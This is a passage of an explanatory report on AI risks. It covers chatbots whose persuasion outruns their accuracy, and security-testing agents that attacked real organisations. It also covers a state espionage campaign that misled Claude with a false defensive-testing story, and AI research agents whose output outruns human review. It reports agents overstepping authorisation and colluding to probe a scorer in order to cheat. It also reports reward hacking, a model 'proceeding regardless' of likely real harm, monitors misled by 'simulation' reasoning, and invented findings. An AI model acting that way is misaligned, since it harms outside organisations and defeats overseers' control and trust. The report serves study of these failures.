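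The accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments also supports the second reading. It reduced false claims without noticeably reducing the number of checkable claims about the theory, which averaged 12.6 per conversation without the instruction and 12.0 with it. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to leave out most of the falsehoods. But this was an easy test, because the comparison model was allowed to lie. The instruction in the political study asked for high-quality facts, and accuracy still fell. A policy debate may also require statistics that a model doesn't have, while the standard objections to well-known conspiracy theories are widely available. A better test would repeat the political experiment with and without an added demand for accuracy, keeping the number of claims the same.

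The evidence suggests that falsehoods are not themselves more persuasive. It would be more worrying if they were, because any training for persuasion would then favour them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Choosing replies for persuasiveness therefore neither favours nor penalises false claims. Accuracy can slip simply because it doesn't affect the score, just as the toy networks learned only the total their score depended on.

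The role of information is less settled than these two studies suggest. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on immigration and the minimum wage. In the first, they too found AI systems more persuasive than human campaigning, in this case short campaign videos. But the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models substantially less so. GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Pushing a model to supply more facts is evidently not always the best way to make it persuasive, so training for persuasion won't necessarily cause the same loss of accuracy.

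The mismatch seems to come mostly from what people ask a model to do and how they score it, while the model's ability to be accurate stays largely intact. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, and the results varied widely between developers. The share of false claims was 41 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 82 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and all three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made false claims less than 4 percent of the time. It argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

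In that experiment, the first three models did what they had been told to do, and did it well. The problem was a dangerous strength combined with a disposition to comply, so teaching them more facts would not have fixed it. The political study is closer to a true critical mismatch because, apart from one test with fabricated information, nobody had asked for falsehoods. In either case, a model could score well on an ordinary factual quiz and still have the problem. Testers would have to measure accuracy while the model is trying to persuade someone.

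### From one conversation to a large audience

A chatbot that persuades better than it informs would cause harm on a large scale only if it reached many people and kept them talking. Its false claims would also have to go unnoticed, the changes in opinion would have to last or be renewed, and its errors would have to push many people in the same direction. Researchers have measured only some of these conditions.

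The best evidence is that people mostly don't notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners are therefore a poor safeguard, so accuracy depends largely on whoever builds and instructs the system.

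It is much less certain that chatbots can hold people's attention outside experiments. The political conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the researchers were paying participants about £12 an hour. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the discussion interesting, though they had still signed up for a paid survey. People may not sustain long political discussions with AI systems in ordinary life, which Hackenburg and colleagues regard as a critical bottleneck.

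None of these experiments measured reach, because the researchers recruited the people who talked to the chatbot. A campaign would have to find its own audience on platforms that may block it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see online content varies far more than how persuasive it is. A less persuasive message that millions of people see could therefore have more influence than a very persuasive conversation that few people start.

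Most of the effect also fades. One month after the 2025 study's first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Researchers contacted participants in the expert comparison again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Talking to the same system every week might renew the effect before it fades, or people might grow tired of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work.

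People can also pass a false belief on, but the conspiracy experiments are mildly reassuring about this risk. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Talking to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, each raised that share by about 9 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. People seem more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim in public than about believing it.

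Corrections also worked well. After participants had heard the case for a theory, a chatbot rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers admitted to participants that the first chatbot had misled them. Someone misled by a real campaign would probably get neither a prompt correction nor an admission from the people responsible.

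The last link, shared error, would most clearly distinguish a popular chatbot from a crowd of unreliable people. If a thousand people make unrelated mistakes about a policy, many of the mistakes will cancel out, but errors won't cancel out if everyone gets the same false statistic from one model. Similarly, one software release can give a whole fleet of robotaxis the same fault. The political experiments were not designed to detect shared error, because their models argued for a balanced mix of positions, so errors favoring one side would tend to offset errors favoring the other. A real campaign would have every copy of the model argue for the same side. Researchers who have the transcripts could start to measure shared error by counting how often the same false claim appears in different people's conversations.

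## Security-testing agents that attacked real organisations

In 2026, AI agents whose job was to attack fictional companies broke into real ones. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. These agents were skilled enough to break into other people's systems, but most of them misjudged whether the systems were real or whether they had permission to attack them. This looks like a critical mismatch between strong hacking skills and weak judgement about their situation. But some of the agents seem to have understood enough to stop and carried on anyway, which would make the problem their disposition rather than their judgement.

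### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack computer systems, partly to find out what safeguards it needs. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden text called the flag. Anthropic runs these exercises without the filters that block misuse of its released models, because the filters would hide what a model can do. This is safe only if the exercise has no connection to real systems.

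On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three incidents, each with a different victim. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

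An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the exercises. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Exercises like these often include realistic details, so a convincing target was not enough to show that anything was wrong.

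The fault appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it seems to have been rare mainly because the circumstances that led to it were rare, as with Cruise's misread collision. In most of the incidents, the agent looked elsewhere only after it had failed to solve its exercise or had lost contact with its target. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds. In these, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the incidents, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The simulation exaggerates the danger, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

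### What each model did when the target looked real

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing. It also regretted inferring Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. A fourth incident, from January, had come to light in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

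Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and counted how often it still took the harmful step.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July disclosure, spent most of its run attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, it plainly described the website and its users as real. It attacked anyway, assuming the company must be part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. None of the four Opus 4.7 runs stopped because the target was real.

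Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry that programmers use to install code. Fifteen outside systems ran it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them exposed its login details, and Mythos 5 used those to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 explained them as scripted characters.

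The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. When its target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours, the model went looking for the machine. It tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another contestant's exercise. Eventually it noticed the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped.

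In July, Anthropic had treated this stop as encouraging because it was the behaviour the company most wanted to see. The reruns make it look more like luck. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach a 50 percent chance of having stopped, and about 400 to reach 90 percent. If instead carrying on once makes the model more likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

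The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's data. Its reasoning did not address whether it had permission to do this.

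| Model | How its reasoning described the target | How the attack ended | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access | A note prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | Briefly as possibly real, then as simulated | The session timed out | A flat statement that the system was live |
| Internal research model | A replica, and finally a real company | It stopped by itself | An inserted thought that the company was real |
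| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget | No reruns |

### Skill, judgement and an open connection

The incidents count as critical mismatches only if an agent of ordinary skill would not have done the same damage. An average office worker could not have broken into these systems, but a competent human security tester could have, because by Anthropic's account Claude used only basic techniques. Its persistence was much more unusual. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. After that many failures, a person would probably have asked the organisers whether the exercise was broken. An older model would probably have lost track of the task much earlier. Nobody has checked this half of the test by running the exercises with a less capable agent, so it rests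 on argument. As in the dragging accident, the strength is a fairly ordinary skill used with unusual independence.

Anthropic has measurements for the other half. With the record unaltered, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69 percent of reruns. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made no difference, since the model already accepted that it was real. Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and most of the remaining interactions involved reading pages or user data. Actions such as scanning the site or changing its data fell from 21 percent to 2 percent. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped all interaction with the site. Supplying what Opus 4.7 had failed to work out therefore easily meets the "less than half" standard.

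A notice forbidding access is an order as well as a fact, so Opus 4.7 may have obeyed it without understanding the situation any better. The internal model provides clearer evidence because the researchers changed only its view of the facts. When they inserted a thought that the company was real, the model stopped in every rerun.

Human error was a third necessary cause. If either company had checked the connection, none of these attacks would have happened, however skilled or confused the agents were. The same is true of several smaller oversights. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in and out of bounds. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. A working exit might well have ended the January run before it did any harm. The attacks could still involve a critical mismatch, because a harm can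 depend on more than two things, but the easiest way to prevent them was to fix the exercise.

The mistake with the connection can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate one, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August 2026, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. An agent with legitimate access still has to judge what it may do online, and most useful agents will have such access outside of tests.

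### Could the models tell?

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it the results the original had received during its run, one at a time and without the surrounding story. It asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" 79 percent of the time. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its steps, called it simulated in 72 percent, and not addressed the question in the rest.

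The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to give a verdict and the original didn't. But the original gave one most of the time, and it was nearly always wrong. The internal model showed a smaller gap while it was deliberately investigating, with 66 percent for the fresh copies and 31 percent for the original. So both models were much better at recognising a real system than their behaviour suggests. An assessor who tested that ability by asking direct questions would have given Mythos 5 a fairly good score and missed the danger.

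Opus 4.7 is a fairly clear case of weak situational judgement. When the researchers interrupted it to ask whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted it had none. It could work out that it lacked authorisation when questioned, but when the researchers reran the tests without asking, it raised the issue only 1.5 percent of the time.

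Mythos 5's behaviour is more troubling. The researchers added signs that the registry was real just before the point where the model committed to publishing the package. With these signs, the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it took the next step about 45 percent of the time with or without them. In one rerun it said that this looked like the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Recognising that the target might be real did not make it less likely to continue, which suggests a disposition to proceed anyway.

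Mythos 5's answers to questions support the same conclusion. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although the evidence had grown stronger. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it its answer would stay private. When they asked why it was carrying on despite a risk it had just admitted, it mostly withdrew the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time.

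However, when a line in the record stated that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it searched for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop. Needing that much proof would be reckless when real organisations could be harmed, even if the model always stopped once it had the proof.

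A reminder to stay within the named systems made Mythos 5 stop 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two models. Neither a failure to understand the rule nor a settled preference for breaking it explains this well, because either should have made the model ignore the reminder in both positions. The model's own recent activity seems to weaken the effect of what it was told.

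On this evidence, Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 mostly failed to raise the right question. The internal model raised it but leaned towards the convenient answer. However, when the instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. Mythos 5 showed both poor judgement and a readiness to risk harming others to finish the task.

These conclusions come from Anthropic, which built the models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the transcripts. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation. METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using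 AI to speed up its own development?*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was far larger, and there is less doubt about what the agents understood. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had contacted one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days in July 2026, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

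The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a dishonest solution, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators inferred that this was the main reason the agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a wish to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer.

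Opus 4.7 told itself that the victim was part of the exercise, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one of these agents concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task, and many acknowledged that it wasn't. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents observed limits. One refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher from an account that the agents had broken into, because this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. So the agents could apply an ethical rule, but a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

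The two-way test gives an odd result here. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI used a scorer that read their records. If they had known it did not, they could have submitted the answers they had already obtained by cheating, and most would have had no reason to attack anyone. In that narrow sense, correcting a mistake would have protected Hugging Face. But the mistake only gave the agents a motive. They also knew they had no permission, which should have stopped them whatever they believed about the scorer. The combination was therefore a dangerous strength, increased by cooperation, and a tendency to override known limits.

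One weakness of the evidence is that it relies on analysis by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors those copies made. The errors reveal a weakness of AI as an investigator, and bear on AI research more generally, but they don't show that the attacking agents were confused. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which would make the attackers look better than they were. The conclusion that the agents knew they were out of bounds goes against that bias, because it makes them look worse.

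Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in which every technical step was deliberately easy. None of the company's eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38 percent of runs. The variant's training had encouraged *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. The ordinary Opus 4.8 could presumably follow the easy steps just as well, so the difference must lie mainly in what the training had made the variant inclined to do, rather than in its skill.

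### Why the remedy differs

An agent that attacks because it hasn't checked whose system it has reached needs better information and the habit of checking. Clear boundaries in the instructions would help, as would a notice like the one that restrained Opus 4.7. Such a notice would not have stopped most of the Hugging Face attackers, because they already had the information about where the boundary was. Stopping them would have required different training or an external barrier.

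Anthropic has some evidence that training can help. It makes an ordinary training task impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version trained without them because staff found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider set of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The released model scored about 4.1.

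As with the persuasive chatbots, a developer probably made a mismatch worse while trying to improve its product. A model that keeps going is more useful on almost every task, and the drawback appears only in unusual situations.

Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 percent of the training episodes it examined, and the rate did not increase as training went on, so it would be too simple to conclude that training for results directly taught Mythos 5 to rationalise. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. One possibility it raises is that the model may have learned to assume that something isn't real when it is unsure, because many training tasks are simulated and the assumption is usually correct there. Anthropic also objects to reasoning from "this is a simulation" to "anything goes", because a model can't reliably tell when it is not in a simulation.

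Newer models do better than Mythos 5, but whether they do better than older models depends on the test. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in a broken capture-the-flag exercise, and the share in which it tried to cross its workspace boundary during ordinary programming and data tasks.

| Model | Harmful action in the exercise | Boundary crossing in ordinary tasks |
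|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Only the second column fits that idea. The newest models took severely harmful actions in the exercise only when they reasoned, correctly, that it was a simulation. The exercise may overstate how harmfully they would act on the real internet, or they may have been using the same excuse that Mythos 5 used when it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

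Barriers outside the model can be built without settling whether the cause is a weakness or a disposition. Properly isolating the exercises would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the company found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three it tested. But a barrier that relies on the model's account of events can repeat the model's misjudgement. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning referred to a simulation and the monitor treated the actions as having no real consequences. When given only the actions, it flagged about half. In the internal model's attack, however, the monitor caught the harm only because the model had written that it was doing harm. A reviewer would need to judge the actions both with and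 without the agent's explanation.

### When people supply the false story

The testers misled Claude about its surroundings by accident, but people can also do it on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. They claimed to work for a legitimate security company and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests, and Claude accepted this account.

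The campaign meets the strength side of the two-way test more clearly than the weakness side, since the operators depended on Claude to do most of the work. The weakness is harder to assess because security companies do hire people to attack their clients' systems, and the request looks much the same whether or not the client has agreed. Better judgement might make a model ask for evidence of permission, or notice that the list of targets doesn't look like a list of clients. An assessor could test for both behaviours. But better judgement won't expose every competent lie, so the company that provides the model also has to check who its users are.

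Claude also had a weakness that hindered the attackers. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The attackers had to check its findings, which slowed them down, but they still got into some organisations.

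## AI that does research faster than it can judge it

AI agents can now do most of the practical work in AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. They are less reliable at *research judgement*, which means deciding which questions are worth pursuing, what evidence would settle them and when to give up on an approach. Anyone who delegates research to an agent therefore has to check its findings, as the attackers who used Claude for espionage did. If agents' engineering skill lets them produce findings faster than people can check them, they could spread errors that better judgement would have caught.

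### Two unpublished questions

Published research questions are a poor test of judgement, because an agent may already have seen the answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore took one question from each of two papers that were not yet public, which human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent, which wrote its own paper. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper like any other submission.

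The first question was whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's internal parameters. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. When new data differ from the old, these models can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. It had to work without the correct answers for the new data, which in practice often arrive late or never.

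Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full internet access. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. They also did all the engineering themselves, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. The team stepped in only to patch the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Nine of 11 colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

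### Why the authors rejected both papers

The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits. The agent also trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait by counting such words, which could make the agent's control over the trait look better than it was.

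Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent considered six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours, and tried no others in the 110 hours left before the original deadline.

Each agent could also call on a reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the same faults that the human authors did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not start again. As with the fresh copies of Mythos 5, a model that saw the evidence separately did better than one in the middle of a long job. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one.

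Kirgis and colleagues blame the failures on poor judgement and a lack of creativity, while some of their coauthors think the agents became locked into their first approach. Dishonesty doesn't explain the failures, because the agents dropped the attractive claims they started with when the evidence went against them, and Nguyen praised his paper's honesty.

The team repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset to test its alarm on, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But the team judged that its experiments were still too small and that it contributed nothing new.

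Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were coauthors of the evaluation. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and it has released the reviews so that others can check its interpretation. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research, but it plans to include Fable 5 in later experiments.

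The alarm paper's conclusion comes close to passing the two-way test. An agent that was poor at engineering could not have run the hundreds of experiments behind the conclusion, and one with sound judgement would not have drawn it. The conclusion did no harm because the first person to assess it had spent months on the same question, but most research does not get a reader that well prepared.

### Where the same model succeeded

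Opus 4.8 did much better on research that came with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to build agents that train other models to behave better. The team chose ten common problems, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model, and shared the results.

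An agent's score was based on how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

Share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies together the share of the gap closed on each one and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not do well by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

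For all ten problems, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations. The methods reduced the problems but did not eliminate them.

Several features of the experiment made these results checkable. A way to score methods existed before the research began, and each attempt took about half an hour of training, so the agents could test roughly 150 methods per problem. They described each method before seeing its result, which stopped them from inventing a rationale afterwards. An automated monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model, and another check disqualified methods that damaged general ability. The team found cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts and reported none of those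 methods as a success. The agents could learn from the score that an idea was bad after about half an hour, whereas an agent in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues had to judge that for itself.

People had supplied some of the judgement in advance by choosing the problems and validating the benchmarks. Using several benchmarks was important because when agents worked on only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

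Human ideas about where to start, however, made no measurable difference. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and gave one to each of 30 new runs, which did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. This is evidence against the view that AI research needs human taste at every stage. A poor starting point may not matter much when agents can use a score to quickly sort good ideas from bad ones.

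The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven problems with human ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Taking the best of about 150 scores also favours the agents, since some high scores are partly luck.

In another trial, an agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, against 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was trying to raise that score, so the result may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere. Still, it suggests that agents can do useful safety work on large commercial models when people can specify and measure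 the problem.

### What the developers report

Agents in companies usually work under more supervision than either experiment gave them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour.

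Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system did the classification and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure shows that people were still guiding the work, but not how many tasks would have failed without them, because a person might intervene to save an experiment that would otherwise fail or just to express a preference.

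OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI says more directly that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. That describes how OpenAI works but doesn't show that agents would do those jobs badly.

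Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so if they are poor judges of research, both the index and the research will be less reliable.

Knowing that AI leads a quarter of the work also doesn't tell us how much faster the work gets. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median estimate of their own output was about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. The staff may have overestimated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier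 Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But both figures could be roughly right if people produce far more code and then wait for something else.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

### When output outruns review

The best evidence about review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of its *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

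The company reached the goal in April 2026. Each active developer now submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume was 3.1 times as high because the number of developers had also grown, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
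| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 a year later for every 100 in early 2025. If the "before" shares apply to early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were examining more code than before. But the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99.

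He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers treat as essentially flat.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality once the reviewers have changed, because lenient review also produces a high rate. Reversals are better evidence, since someone has to notice a problem and undo the change. But they don't capture problems that build slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues describe all these measures as coarse. Their results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but they don't rule out a gradual one.

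Much of the lost human review may also have been unnecessary. Software has other safeguards, including automated tests and users who complain when something breaks. A false research finding may not break anything for years, so losing human review was probably less risky for the company than it would be in research. The company's experience shows that output can outgrow human review within a year, but not that the unread code was bad.

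### The argument that technology could outrun judgement

Some writers fear the same imbalance on a much larger scale. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many hard philosophical questions, which might include what is worth wanting and whose interests count. Dai considers several approaches. People could answer the questions in advance, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build it into AI. AI could learn such reasoning from people. Humanity could also halt technological progress for a long time to reflect, or AI systems could protect users who care about these questions until someone answers them. Dai expects something to go wrong with most of these approaches, given competition and the difficulty of coordinating.

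The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a more immediate version of this problem in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that raises a measurable number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, where people often disagree about what a good answer would look like. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate and therefore the hardest to hand over to AI safely. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Dai, partly because automated experiments could help people find better ways to check conceptual work.

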